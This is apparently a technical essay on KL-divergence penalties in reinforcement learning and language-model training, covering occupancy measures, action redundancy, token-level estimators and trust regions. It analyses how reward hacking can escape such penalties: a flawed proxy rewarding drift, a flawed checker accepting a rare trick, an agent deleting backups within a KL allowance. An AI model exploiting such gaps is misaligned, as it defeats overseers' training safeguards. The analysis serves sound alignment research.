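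The swings were much milder for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, even though the humanoid has far more joints to control. Block and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter language model on children's stories and had successive checkpoints continue the same opening, always picking the most probable token. One continuation stayed the same for nine checkpoints, then became a different story after the next update. Since a different text is a different state, this comparison directly shows a change in visited states.

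Foster and colleagues seem to report the opposite for the same walking task, but they tested policies after training, while the swings Block and colleagues found occurred during training. Foster and colleagues cloned a deterministic expert with the log loss at several run lengths, scaling rewards so that the expert earned about 1 at each length. The shortfall in reward did not grow with run length, and in the Atari game BeamRider it shrank slightly. The two networks in the table also matched the expert's reward by the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen to zero. Cloning can thus work well over long runs even though many policies with almost the same loss would fail.

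Foster and colleagues did find a larger shortfall at longer horizons in a task that required closing nested brackets in the right order. They attributed this to the expert needing a more complex network as the strings get longer. All of these results concern reward rather than visited states.

The training method also affects how much a small parameter change matters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far a trained policy's parameters can move before half of 64 perturbed copies can no longer perform the task. For evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random changes to its parameters, this distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as for a standard gradient-based method, depending on the threshold. The comparison uses parameter distance and return, so it doesn't translate directly into KL or visited states.

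### Where the reference has no data

A KL penalty on fresh rollouts compares the trained policy with the reference policy in the states the trained policy reaches. Many reference policies are networks trained on data, so their action probabilities in unfamiliar states are extrapolations.

The 843 nats in the vehicle example depend on a reference that pushes back toward the middle from 400 positions away. The reference's runs go beyond 16 positions less than once in a million steps, so a network trained on them would have almost no examples from further out. Suppose such a network pushes back correctly within 16 positions but happens to push outward by 0.05x beyond them. If the designer uses this network as the reference, the KL is at most 1.28 nats per step until the vehicle passes 16 positions. After that, the KL is zero, even though the vehicle is still speeding away.

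More data of the same kind wouldn't prevent this. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems whose experts take the same actions everywhere on the demonstrated line but different actions off it, so no number of demonstrations on the line can determine the right behaviour elsewhere.

Wider coverage helps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out enough and the expert corrects deviations. Noise in the expert's actions can provide that spread. In a small informal test by Block and colleagues, adding noise so that the expert had to demonstrate recoveries seemed to reduce the swings in reward considerably.

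If the reference network's training data has no examples of recovery, a KL penalty can discourage recovery. Suppose the network was trained on drivers who never left the road, for whom going straight was nearly always right. In a ditch, it still assigns 99% probability to going straight and 1% to turning back. A trained policy that copies these probabilities has a KL of zero and stays in the ditch. A policy that always turns back has a KL of 4.6 nats at that step, which lowers its reward by 0.46 at β = 0.1.

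## Large action differences that leave the visited states alone

In the ditch, turning back adds 4.6 nats to the action-level KL and changes where the car goes from then on. Other action changes add just as much without affecting where the agent goes. A penalty on action-level KL penalizes both equally.

### Interchangeable actions

Suppose a machine has two buttons on the same circuit. The reference policy presses the left button 99% of the time and the right button 1% of the time, and the trained policy does the reverse. The action-level KL is

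0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats.

The machine receives the same signal either way, so the two policies visit exactly the same states. Over 1,000 steps, their summed KL is about 4,500 nats, compared with 6.9 nats for the door in the hallway, which moved nearly the whole run into a different region.

Real machines have approximate versions of the two buttons. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, describe a robot hand with redundant joints, in which countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. They study how to imitate an expert from recordings of states without actions, and work out how much the missing actions matter.

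Their derivation compares two policies by the triples they produce: a state, an action and the next state. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they do for whole trajectories, so the KL between the distributions of triples equals the KL between the state-action occupancies. The same KL also splits another way, into a part for the transition (the state and the next state) and a part for which action caused that transition:

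KL(state-action occupancies) = KL(transition occupancies) + inverse dynamics disagreement.

The last term is the average KL between the two policies' action distributions, given the transition. It is zero if only one action can produce each transition. In the two-button example, it equals the full 4.5 nats.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a training objective doesn't account for such duplicates. Their agent starts in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and has to reach the top left. It can move in four directions, but the action for moving right is duplicated so that it appears n times. They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards entropy, or randomness, in the choice of actions. Apart from a constant, this entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty on KL divergence from a uniformly random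 policy. With 35 copies of "right", a uniformly random policy moves right 92% of the time, and moving in all four directions equally often incurs a KL penalty of 1.36 nats per step.

As n grew, the standard agent stopped reaching the goal, and a map of its visits shows that it stayed near the start. A second agent received its bonus for the entropy of the next state instead, which in a deterministic environment is equivalent to treating all actions with the same result as one action. This agent reached the goal, and its action frequencies were far from uniform. This is one of the few experiments that show action frequencies and visited states side by side, although the environment included duplicate actions by design.

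### Sharpening

A policy can also have a large KL from the reference because it has become less random. If the reference picks evenly among four actions that have the same effect and the trained policy always picks the same one, KL(trained ‖ reference) is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per step, or nearly 1,400 nats over 1,000 steps. KL(reference ‖ trained) is infinite, because the trained policy never takes three of the actions that the reference takes.

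Training often has this effect. A Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a policy can settle on one of several equally good actions without losing reward. Sharpening can also improve a policy. Suppose the reference takes the best of four actions 90% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly from all four. Removing the random choices produces a divergence of ln(1/0.925) ≈ 0.078 nats per step, about 16 times that produced by the 55/45 walker's bias.

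The size of the KL doesn't indicate whether sharpening is harmless. If the unbiased walker on the endless line starts to step right every time, the KL is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per step, half the KL from settling on one of the four equivalent actions. Yet after 1,000 steps the walker is 1,000 positions from where it started.

### Slow systems

Actions with opposite effects can cancel if the system responds slowly. Suppose a motor takes commands from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward), and its speed moves 1% of the way toward the command at each step. The reference policy gives the command 0 in 98% of steps and each extreme in 1%. The trained policy always picks one of the extremes, with equal probability. The action-level KL is ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9 nats per step, but the speed stays close to zero under both policies, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the reference and 0.07 for the trained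 policy.

Whether this counts as visiting the same states depends on the measure and on how much noise the environment adds. If wind alone makes the speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total variation distance between the two speed distributions is about 0.03. In still air it is more than 0.5, because total variation distance counts a small difference in speed as much as a large one.

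Slow dynamics smooth out rapid changes in action but not a steady bias. If the trained policy now picks full forward 55% of the time instead of 50%, this adds only 0.005 nats of divergence per step. It raises the average speed by 0.1, and in the windy case it shifts the speed distribution by 0.19 in total variation. That shift is about six times as large as the one from the earlier change, although the added divergence is nearly 800 times smaller.

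In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues studied policies like the motor's in simulated robots. They explain why trained agents tend toward bang-bang control, which uses only the extreme values of each action. If reward depends only on states, and an action affects the motion in proportion to its size, then at each moment the total future reward is a straight-line function of the action. Unless that line is flat, it is highest at one end of the action's limited range, so the best action is full force in one direction or the other.

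In four reinforcement learning algorithms, "Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?" replaces the usual Gaussian policy, which can choose any value in the action range, with one that can choose only the minimum or maximum. Such a policy has infinite KL divergence from any policy with a smooth density over the range. On eight standard tasks, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, the restricted policies generally earned about as much reward as the originals. The exceptions included cart-pole tasks with one of the algorithms and a finger-spinning task with another.

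The gap in actions was smaller than the two designs suggest. For one of the algorithms, Seyde and colleagues sorted the actions from 1,000 steps into 11 bins and found that the Gaussian policies had also learned to favour the extremes, particularly in the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. They also trained new bang-bang policies to copy a Gaussian teacher, and these did well on every task except the humanoid.

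Both kinds of policy also coped similarly with delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings. The authors suggest this may be because the robot's dynamics act as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and smooths out fast ones. But they measured rewards and actions, and did not compare state visitation distributions. They did plot a few pendulum trajectories and the area that a freely moving point covered during exploration, and the bang-bang policy covered more ground than the Gaussian one. The experiments show that very different policy designs can earn similar rewards, but not that they visit the same states.

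### The second part of Proposition 3.1

The environment that Laidlaw and colleagues built for their Proposition 3.1, where a policy that never left the first state lost nearly all of its return, also contains a large action difference with almost no effect on the visited states. In the second state, which the agent never leaves, one action earns 1 per step and the other earns 1 − δ/2. The reference policy takes the better action with probability

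q = e^(−c₂/γ),

where c₂ can be any number the designer of the example likes. The optimal policy leaves the first state at once and then takes the better action at every step. Its action-level KL in the second state is ln(1/q) = c₂/γ. It spends a share γ of its discounted time there, so the average KL is at least c₂. Any limit on the average below c₂ therefore rules out the optimal policy.

With the earlier values (δ = 0.1 and γ ≈ 0.9995) and c₂ = 10, the reference takes the better action about once in 22,000 steps. The occupancies are:

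| State and action | Reference policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| First state, stay | 4.7% | 0 |
| First state, leave | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Second state, worse action | 95.2% | 0 |
| Second state, better action | 0.004% | 99.95% |

Both policies spend at least 95% of their discounted time in the second state. The total variation distance between their state visitation distributions is 0.047, but the distance between their state-action occupancies is 0.9995, almost the maximum of 1.

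Laidlaw and colleagues use the proposition to argue for comparing occupancies instead of actions. Its second part supports only the state-only version. The KL between the state-action occupancies is 10.05 nats, slightly more than the average action-level KL of 10.00. This is no accident, because the chain rule gives

KL(state-action occupancies) = KL(state visitation distributions) + average action-level KL.

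The average here uses the trained policy's states and the same discounting as the occupancies. So at the same β, the state-action penalty for a harmless change of action is never smaller than the usual penalty.

The optimal policy also earns little more than a policy close to the reference. The reference has a return of about 0.905, and the optimal policy has a return of 1. A policy that leaves the first state at once but then acts like the reference has a return of 0.95, and its average KL is only 0.002 nats. The other 10 nats add the last 0.05. Making that gain much larger would break the first part of the proposition, which requires a reference that earns nearly the maximum even though it almost always takes the worse action.

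### What each measure charges for

The measures rank the examples very differently:

| Change of policy | Average action KL | State visitation KL | Transition KL | State-action KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door to a separate region, 1,000 steps | 0.0069 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Swapping the two buttons | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Always the same one of four equivalent actions | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Optimal policy in Proposition 3.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 |
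| Reversing direction on the ring (55/45) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average action-level KL is about 650 times as large for the buttons as for the door. The state-action KL is larger for the door because it adds the shift in states, but it still includes the full action-level KL for the buttons. Only the two measures that leave out the action itself are zero for the buttons.

Those two measures differ on the ring from Liu and colleagues, where the policies visit every position equally often but make different moves between positions. The reward there depends on the moves, and only the transition KL reflects the difference in them.

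### How harmless changes use up the allowance

If two actions have the same reward and the same consequences, the exact optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's odds between them. Changes that leave the visited states alone can still arise and use up the KL allowance when they bring some small benefit, when the policy's design forces them (as with bang-bang control), or when the policy drifts during training.

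Suppose β is 0.1 in the second state of Proposition 3.1. The better action earns 0.05 more, so the best policy multiplies that action's odds by e^(0.05/0.1) ≈ 1.65 but still takes it only about once in 13,000 steps. For the policy to take it half the time, the designer has to lower β to 0.005. Now suppose the same agent also has to walk the line from the earlier example, where a flaw in the proxy scores steps to the right 0.02 higher. At β = 0.1 it steps right 55% of the time. At β = 0.005 the odds of stepping right rise to e^(0.02/0.005) ≈ 55, so it steps right 98% of the time. Lowering β to get an improvement that hardly moves the agent between states therefore also increases the harmful drift.

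A fixed limit on divergence has the same weakness. If it allows a policy to settle on one of four equivalent actions for 1,000 steps, which takes 1,386 nats, it also allows 200 doors at 6.9 nats each.

Results from Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulation, in which the policy sets the level of lockdown, fit this pattern. With an action-level KL penalty, the median true reward stayed between −12.4 and −12.2 as they lowered the penalty's coefficient from 1.2 to 0.006, close to the reference policy's −12.26. At 0.003, the median fell to −23.5. No setting they tried allowed a clear improvement without also allowing reward hacking. They did not check whether harmless action changes used up the allowed divergence, so the result is only suggestive.

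One remedy is to merge equivalent actions before computing the KL, which means comparing the two policies' distributions over the next state. Swapping the buttons or settling on one of four equivalent actions then adds nothing to the KL. For the optimal policy in Proposition 3.1, only the 0.002 nats from leaving the first state immediately remain.

Baram and colleagues find equivalent actions without a full model of the environment by training a network to predict which action led from one state to the next. In a deterministic environment, two actions are equivalent in a state if the network, given the state that one of them leads to, still assigns the other a positive probability. In practice they use a small threshold instead of zero. They applied this to Atari games, using every two-move sequence as an action. In several games the standard algorithm gained nothing from the longer list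 of actions, while theirs scored better. They take this as a sign that large action spaces contain much redundancy, although a higher score doesn't measure how many actions overlap.

Merging actions that lead to the same state removes false alarms, but it doesn't help with the horizon problem, and the door in the hallway still adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence. In text, every different word creates a different state, so there is nothing to merge even when two sentences mean the same thing.

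### When the action itself matters

The case for ignoring actions holds only if actions matter solely through the states they lead to. Suppose pressing the right-hand button also charges a customer's account, and the true reward is 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The trained policy's return is 0.01 instead of 0.99, but the state-only measure is still zero. The state-action occupancies are 0.98 apart, which equals the drop in return.

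Laidlaw and colleagues prove a state-only version of their guarantee, but it requires a reward that depends on the state alone. Their environment for Proposition 3.1 doesn't meet this condition, because the reward in the second state depends only on the action. A limit on the state-only measure allows the optimal policy there, but it would also allow a policy that switched from a good action to one that earned nothing.

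On physical machines, actions nearly always use energy or cause wear. Seyde and colleagues warn that bang-bang control, which does well in simulation, can wear out real hardware and waste energy. In a simulated cart-pole task that penalises large actions, their bang-bang policy swung the pole up and balanced it along a path that looked optimal. It still received less reward than the Gaussian policy, because it had to keep applying full force while the pole stood upright. In imitation learning, Yang and colleagues try to reduce disagreement about actions, since the reward in many tasks depends on actions as well as states. Their method, which adds terms to reduce this disagreement, outperformed other methods that learn from states alone.

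Some of these harms are missing from the state only because the designer left out the variables that would record them. If the state includes motor wear or the customer's account balance, the actions are no longer interchangeable. A designer can also add the previous action to the state, as Seyde and colleagues did to penalise abrupt changes. A state-only measure then also compares actions, one step late, and again counts the two buttons as different.

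The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues don't settle which version is better. They trained policies with a KL penalty on either kind of occupancy in four tasks, with five random seeds each. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, where higher is better:

| Task | Reference policy | State-only penalty | State-action penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −1.34 | −1.25 |
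| Pandemic | −12.26 | −10.24 | −11.73 |
| Glucose, in thousands | −72.6 | −58.4 | −48.9 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 7.07 | 6.86 |

The state-only penalty did better than the state-action penalty in two tasks and worse in the other two. In the traffic task, its results had a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand across seeds, so at least one run must have failed badly. Laidlaw and colleagues write that leaving the action out of the comparison seemed to help in the glucose task because the true reward depends mainly on the patient's state, but their reported medians favour the state-action penalty. The distinction between the two penalties is less clear in this task because the policy's observations can include the insulin already delivered.

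## Language models and agents that use tools

If the state includes the previous action, a measure that compares only states also compares actions. Text generation is the extreme case, because a language model's state contains every action it has taken.

### Why token KL and occupancy KL agree in text

For text, the upper bound given earlier on the KL divergence between two policies' state-action occupancies is exact. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this in Lemma A.7, which requires a deterministic environment where only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Plain text generation meets both conditions because the environment only appends the chosen token, and the resulting text contains every chosen token in order.

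The proof starts with the occupancy of a text of t tokens together with one particular next token:

(1−γ) · γᵗ · π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ|sₜ).

The factor (1−γ)γᵗ is the same for both policies, so the same calculation as for whole trajectories gives

KL between the occupancies = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …,

where D_t is the average KL at token t. In most environments the right-hand side is only an upper limit, because several histories lead to the same state and their ratios partly average out. A text has only one history, so nothing averages out.

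The right-hand side is a sum, not a per-token mean. Laidlaw and colleagues write the usual penalty with an extra factor of 1−γ, which makes it a mean, but remove that factor for the lemma.

A designer can compensate for averaging the penalty over tokens by using a larger β if all responses have the same length. But if lengths vary, a policy can lower its average penalty by adding text that the reference policy is also likely to generate, because the divergence from a single decision is then averaged over more tokens.

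The lemma holds only for KL. Laidlaw and colleagues instead recommend the χ² divergence, which sums (P − Q)²/Q over all outcomes and grows much faster than KL when the trained policy does things the reference rarely does. If the trained policy splits 55/45 between two options and the reference splits 50/50, the χ² divergence is 0.01. Over 1,000 such independent choices, the token-level values add up to 10, but the χ² divergence between the whole sequences is about 21,000. The two calculations agree only if the designer treats the whole response as a single action.

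### Adding tools

Tools violate the lemma's first condition, determinism, because a search engine may return different pages for the same query and a program may fail on one run and succeed on the next. The result still holds if the state is the full transcript, including every tool output. Given everything before it, each tool output has the same probability under both policies, so that probability cancels, just as the environment's probabilities did for trajectories.

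Suppose an agent calls a server that returns an error 20% of the time. After an error, the agent either retries or gives up. The reference policy retries with probability 0.5 and the trained policy with probability 0.9, and they act identically otherwise. The KL after an error is 0.37 nats, so the expected sum of the per-step KLs is 0.2 × 0.37 ≈ 0.074 nats. Computing the KL between the two distributions of transcripts gives the same figure. In those distributions, 80% of runs have no error under either policy. The trained policy retries in 18% of runs and gives up in 2%, while the reference policy does each in 10%.

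The cancellation also applies to facts the agent never sees, such as the contents of an unopened file. A policy can act only on the transcript, so once the transcript is known, the probability of each possible file is the same under both policies. The same is true of a user's replies, provided the user reacts to the conversation and not to knowing which model they are talking to. A limit on the summed KL therefore also limits harm that does not appear in the transcript.

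Tool-output tokens don't belong in the sum, because the model didn't choose them. Including them can even make the estimated KL negative. Suppose a test passes 70% of the time, and the trained model assigns a pass probability 0.9 while the reference model assigns it 0.5. The average log-ratio on that output is 0.7 · ln(1.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.2) ≈ −0.07 nats. A training run that included this term in its KL penalty would slightly reward the agent for calling the tool.

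Many agents also shorten their history by deleting or summarising old messages. Different histories can then lead to the same context, so the summed token KL is again only an upper bound on the KL between the distributions of contexts.

Laidlaw and colleagues predict that action divergence and occupancy divergence will probably differ once developers optimise agents over multi-turn conversations or with tools. Their language-model experiment scored single responses, so it doesn't test this. The argument above suggests that the two differ when the designer compares states of the world outside the transcript, but that adding turns or tools isn't enough to make them differ if the designer compares full transcripts and adds up the KL.

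### From transcripts to the outside world

Let the state be the condition of the files, accounts and machines that an agent can change. Many transcripts lead to the same world state, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL between the two distributions of world states at any moment is at most the summed token KL up to then. This limit can be far too high:

| Change in the agent's behaviour | Summed token KL | KL between world states |
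|---|---|---|
| Rewording 500 tokens of reasoning, at 0.1 nats each | 50 | 0 |
| Always using the same one of four equivalent delete commands | 1.39 | 0 |
| Always deleting the backups, which the reference does in 1 run in 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

A limit of 10 nats would rule out the rewording and allow the deletion.

The world can also return to an earlier state. If an agent creates a temporary file and then deletes it, the disk is as it was, but both commands stay in the transcript. Once two runs separate, their transcripts therefore never match again, which was the worst case for the earlier bounds, although their world states may match again within a few steps. So the forecast is right for world states, but the summed token KL can overstate the shift in them and can't understate it.

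The designer again chooses what counts as the world. If an agent rewords an email before sending it, the recipient's mailbox ends up with different contents, so a complete description of the world would count the paraphrase as a difference too. To ignore it, someone has to decide which differences in wording matter, and that isn't obvious in advance.

### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

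Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B. One trained version came from DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other from SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. They compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models at each position in the trained models' responses to problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

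The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It averages the KL from each distribution to the midpoint between them, so it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given texts, changed the distribution at many more positions.

Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to high-level decisions about how to approach a problem, and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses varied a lot, with isolated spikes throughout.

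To find out how much these few positions matter, they let one model write and the other intervene. At each position they compared the two distributions, and where the divergence exceeded a threshold, they drew the token from the intervening model. The writing model then continued from the changed text. The results for the 2024 competition were:

| Writing model | Intervening model | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
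|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew, so the gains didn't depend on a single token. The first few interventions had a measurable effect, although the model writing the response then finished it alone.

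The base model's tokens mostly looked plausible in context, and many seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Meng and colleagues conclude that a word choice that makes no difference to a human reader can still change the direction of the model's reasoning. That would make paraphrase less harmless than in the table of world states. However, their procedure changes dozens of tokens per response, specifically where the models disagree, so it doesn't show how often a single synonym matters.

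The experiment measured accuracy, not summed KL, but the gain in accuracy gives a lower bound on the sum. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 8.2% to 44.8% requires a summed KL of at least 0.48 nats per response on average, which is 0.00024 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. The real sum may be much larger. For example, if 2% of 1,000 tokens differed by 0.5 nats each and the rest did not differ, the mean would be 0.01 nats per token and the sum would be 10 nats.

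### Forks and uncertain tokens

*Sparse but Critical* also shows that, at the positions that changed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the base model. Training therefore mostly shifted probability among continuations that were already likely.

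Changes at positions where the reference is uncertain add little KL. If the reference gives two tokens equal probability and the trained model gives one of them 90%, the KL is 0.37 nats. If the reference gives the other token 99%, the same change to 90% adds 3.8 nats. A KL penalty therefore pushes changes towards positions where the reference is uncertain. But the DAPO model was trained without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the pattern there.

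*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured this uncertainty as entropy and applied the DAPO training signal only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The paper attributes the gains in reasoning mainly to these tokens and finds that the remaining 80% contributed little or even held training back, particularly for base models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 20% figure describes where the training signal came from, not where the model's behaviour changed, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update based on one token changes the probabilities of others. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also changed some of the base model's confident predictions.

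Meng and colleagues also used divergence to guide training. A smaller model's average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when they gave more weight to the tokens that the latest update had changed most, and to 44.9% when they gave more weight to those it had changed least. Because these opposite weightings helped about equally, the results aren't evidence that training should concentrate on the most divergent tokens.

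Text also has forks like the door. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing a single token with another probable one can greatly change the rest of the text. In its example, a story begins with Billy waking up in a hotel or in a spaceship. If the reference writes "spaceship" in one story out of 20 and the trained model always does, that word adds 3 nats of divergence. Over a 500-token story in which the models otherwise agree, the mean divergence is only 0.006 nats per token, even though 95% of the reference's stories are not set on a spaceship and all of the trained model's are.

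### How a token-level loss misses later divergence

The earlier comparison of sequence-level and token-level penalties showed that a token-level penalty ignores an early token's effect on later divergence. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos find this problem in common code, which computes a separate KL loss at each token and adds up the gradients.

Suppose both models begin a response with token B 1% of the time and otherwise with A. After A they agree, and after B they differ by 10 nats summed over the rest of the response, so the summed KL is 0.1 nats. If the trained model instead began with B 50% of the time, the sum would be 6.6 nats, of which 1.6 come from the first token and 5 from the text after it.

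Now suppose B earns 0.5 more reward than A, β is 0.1 and the divergence after B stays at 10 nats. The full penalty subtracts 0.1 × 10 = 1 for that later divergence, so training makes B rarer. A token-level loss pushes the later tokens towards the reference but leaves their divergence out of the update to the first token, so training makes B more common, until the model chooses it about 60% of the time.

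There is a further problem in how programs estimate the KL at a single token. Two estimates are common, and practitioners call them K1 and K3:

K1 = ln(π/π₀) and K3 = π₀/π − 1 + ln(π/π₀),

where π and π₀ are the two models' probabilities for the token that the trained model happened to pick. Both have the right average, but K3 usually varies less. For the 55/45 choice, K1 is 0.095 for one option and −0.105 for the other, while K3 is 0.0044 and 0.0058. Both average 0.005 nats.

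A correct average for the KL doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. A designer can subtract the estimate from the reward or put it into the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations:

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct for the summed KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
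| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, no KL penalty, whatever the coefficient. A model can raise some tokens' probabilities only by lowering others, and the effects of these changes cancel. Shah and colleagues tested coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They saw instabilities at two of the four values for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and at every value except 0.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

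GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, popularized using K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos show that the gradient of this term at each token is the gradient of the KL with the reference as the first argument. In the earlier example of a rarely used door, that order gave 0.69 nats, while the reverse order gave 2.76. The states still come from text the trained model generates, so the overall gradient isn't the gradient of any KL between whole responses.

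How much this matters depends on how far apart the models are. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and found that K3 in the loss gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL to a gradient with the intended order. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. This KL started much further from zero, and K3 in the loss made little progress in reducing it. A gradient that included the effect on later tokens reduced the summed KL faster than the best token-level version. Shah and colleagues also report better results with the unbiased version, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

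*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in another way. Its estimator computes the KL over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. For the 55/45 choice, it returns 0.005 every time. It still relies on sampled texts, so it can miss a rare opening that leads to a large divergence.

### Keeping, resetting or dropping the penalty

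*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the method that Meng and colleagues studied, drops the KL term. It argues that the restriction isn't needed because models learning long chains of reasoning move far from the initial model anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. A penalty could get in the way because the model has to move far, but whether that movement is harmless depends on how reliable the checker is.

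The practice was still in use a year later. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero in both the reward and the loss, and uses the reference model only to compute log-probabilities, which are enough to monitor the KL without penalising it.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the KL penalty in long training runs because it stabilises learning and preserves the variety of the model's outputs. However, as the model moved away from the reference model, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and progress slowed. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the trained model solved this problem.

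After the reference model is reset, the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original model. In the earlier example, a flaw in the proxy scores a step to the right 0.02 higher. With β = 0.1, each training period that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of stepping right by 1.22. If each period starts with a new reference, the policy steps right 88% of the time after ten periods. Its KL from the original reference is 0.33 nats per step, although its KL from the latest reference never exceeds about 0.005.

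Published values of the KL penalty coefficient β range from 0.001 (Tang and Munos) to 1, which Shah and colleagues tried on responses of up to 1,024 tokens. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer 0, and the penalty is β times the summed KL, the best policy multiplies the reference odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 it is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty sets no practical limit, and a model that stays close to its reference does so because training ends early or moves in small steps. If a flawed checker accepts a trick that the reference uses in one response out of a million, always using the trick adds 13.8 nats of KL, which lowers the reward by only 0.014 at β = 0.001.

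Dividing by the number of tokens can make the penalty weaker still, depending on where the division happens. DAPO's objective averages the reward signal for each token over all tokens. A KL term inside the same average is divided by the same number, so its strength relative to the reward is the same as if both were summed. But if the designer subtracts β times the mean token KL from a response's score, only the penalty shrinks. For a response of 1,000 tokens, β = 0.1 on the mean is then equivalent to β = 0.0001 on the summed KL.

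### Trust regions over thousands of tokens

Small differences in token probabilities arise in language-model training even without a reference policy. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference between the model that generates responses and the one that learns from them. The two should be identical, but developers often run them on different software with different numerical precision, and the generating copy may be a few updates old.

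Training uses responses from the generating model to estimate how much an update will improve the reward. The standard theory bounds the error of this estimate by T(T−1)δ, where T is the number of tokens and δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001 nats, the bound is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1.

Li and colleagues derive tighter limits by combining the chain rule with Pinsker's inequality, which makes the limit on the shift in contexts grow only with the square root of the number of tokens. One limit is (4/3) · T^1.5 · δ, which gives 35 in the example. Another uses the summed KL directly and gives 8.2 if the sum is 0.01 nats. They present their method as the first with a meaningful guarantee for long responses, but both values are still above 1. For the T^1.5 limit to fall below 1 at 4,096 tokens, δ must be less than about 0.000003 nats.

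All the limits also depend on the largest token-level KL, and Li and colleagues show that this maximum can be large even when the sum is small. In their example, one context occurs with probability p and has a KL of 1 nat, and every other context has a KL of zero. The sum is p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1. Their method therefore leaves a whole response out of the update if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. This filter doesn't bring the two models closer, and it checks only contexts that appear in sampled responses.

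In their example, the small sum still keeps the change in behaviour small. With a summed KL of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in expected reward between the two models to 0.07, whatever the maximum is. The limit of 8.2 applies instead to the error in the estimated improvement. The estimate adds up thousands of token-level ratios and can be far off even when the two models write almost the same texts.

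## What an action-level penalty can and cannot prevent

A large enough reward outweighs any finite KL penalty, so whether the penalty prevents a hack depends on how much reward the hack gains and how many nats of KL it requires. Suppose training maximises the total proxy reward minus β times the summed KL. In a deterministic environment, the earlier rule for a single decision applies to whole trajectories, so the best policy reweights each trajectory by e^(reward/β). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a language model's responses to a prompt. If chance also affects the outcome, the policy can't make an action's lucky outcomes more likely, so it weights each action by the expected future reward minus later penalties.

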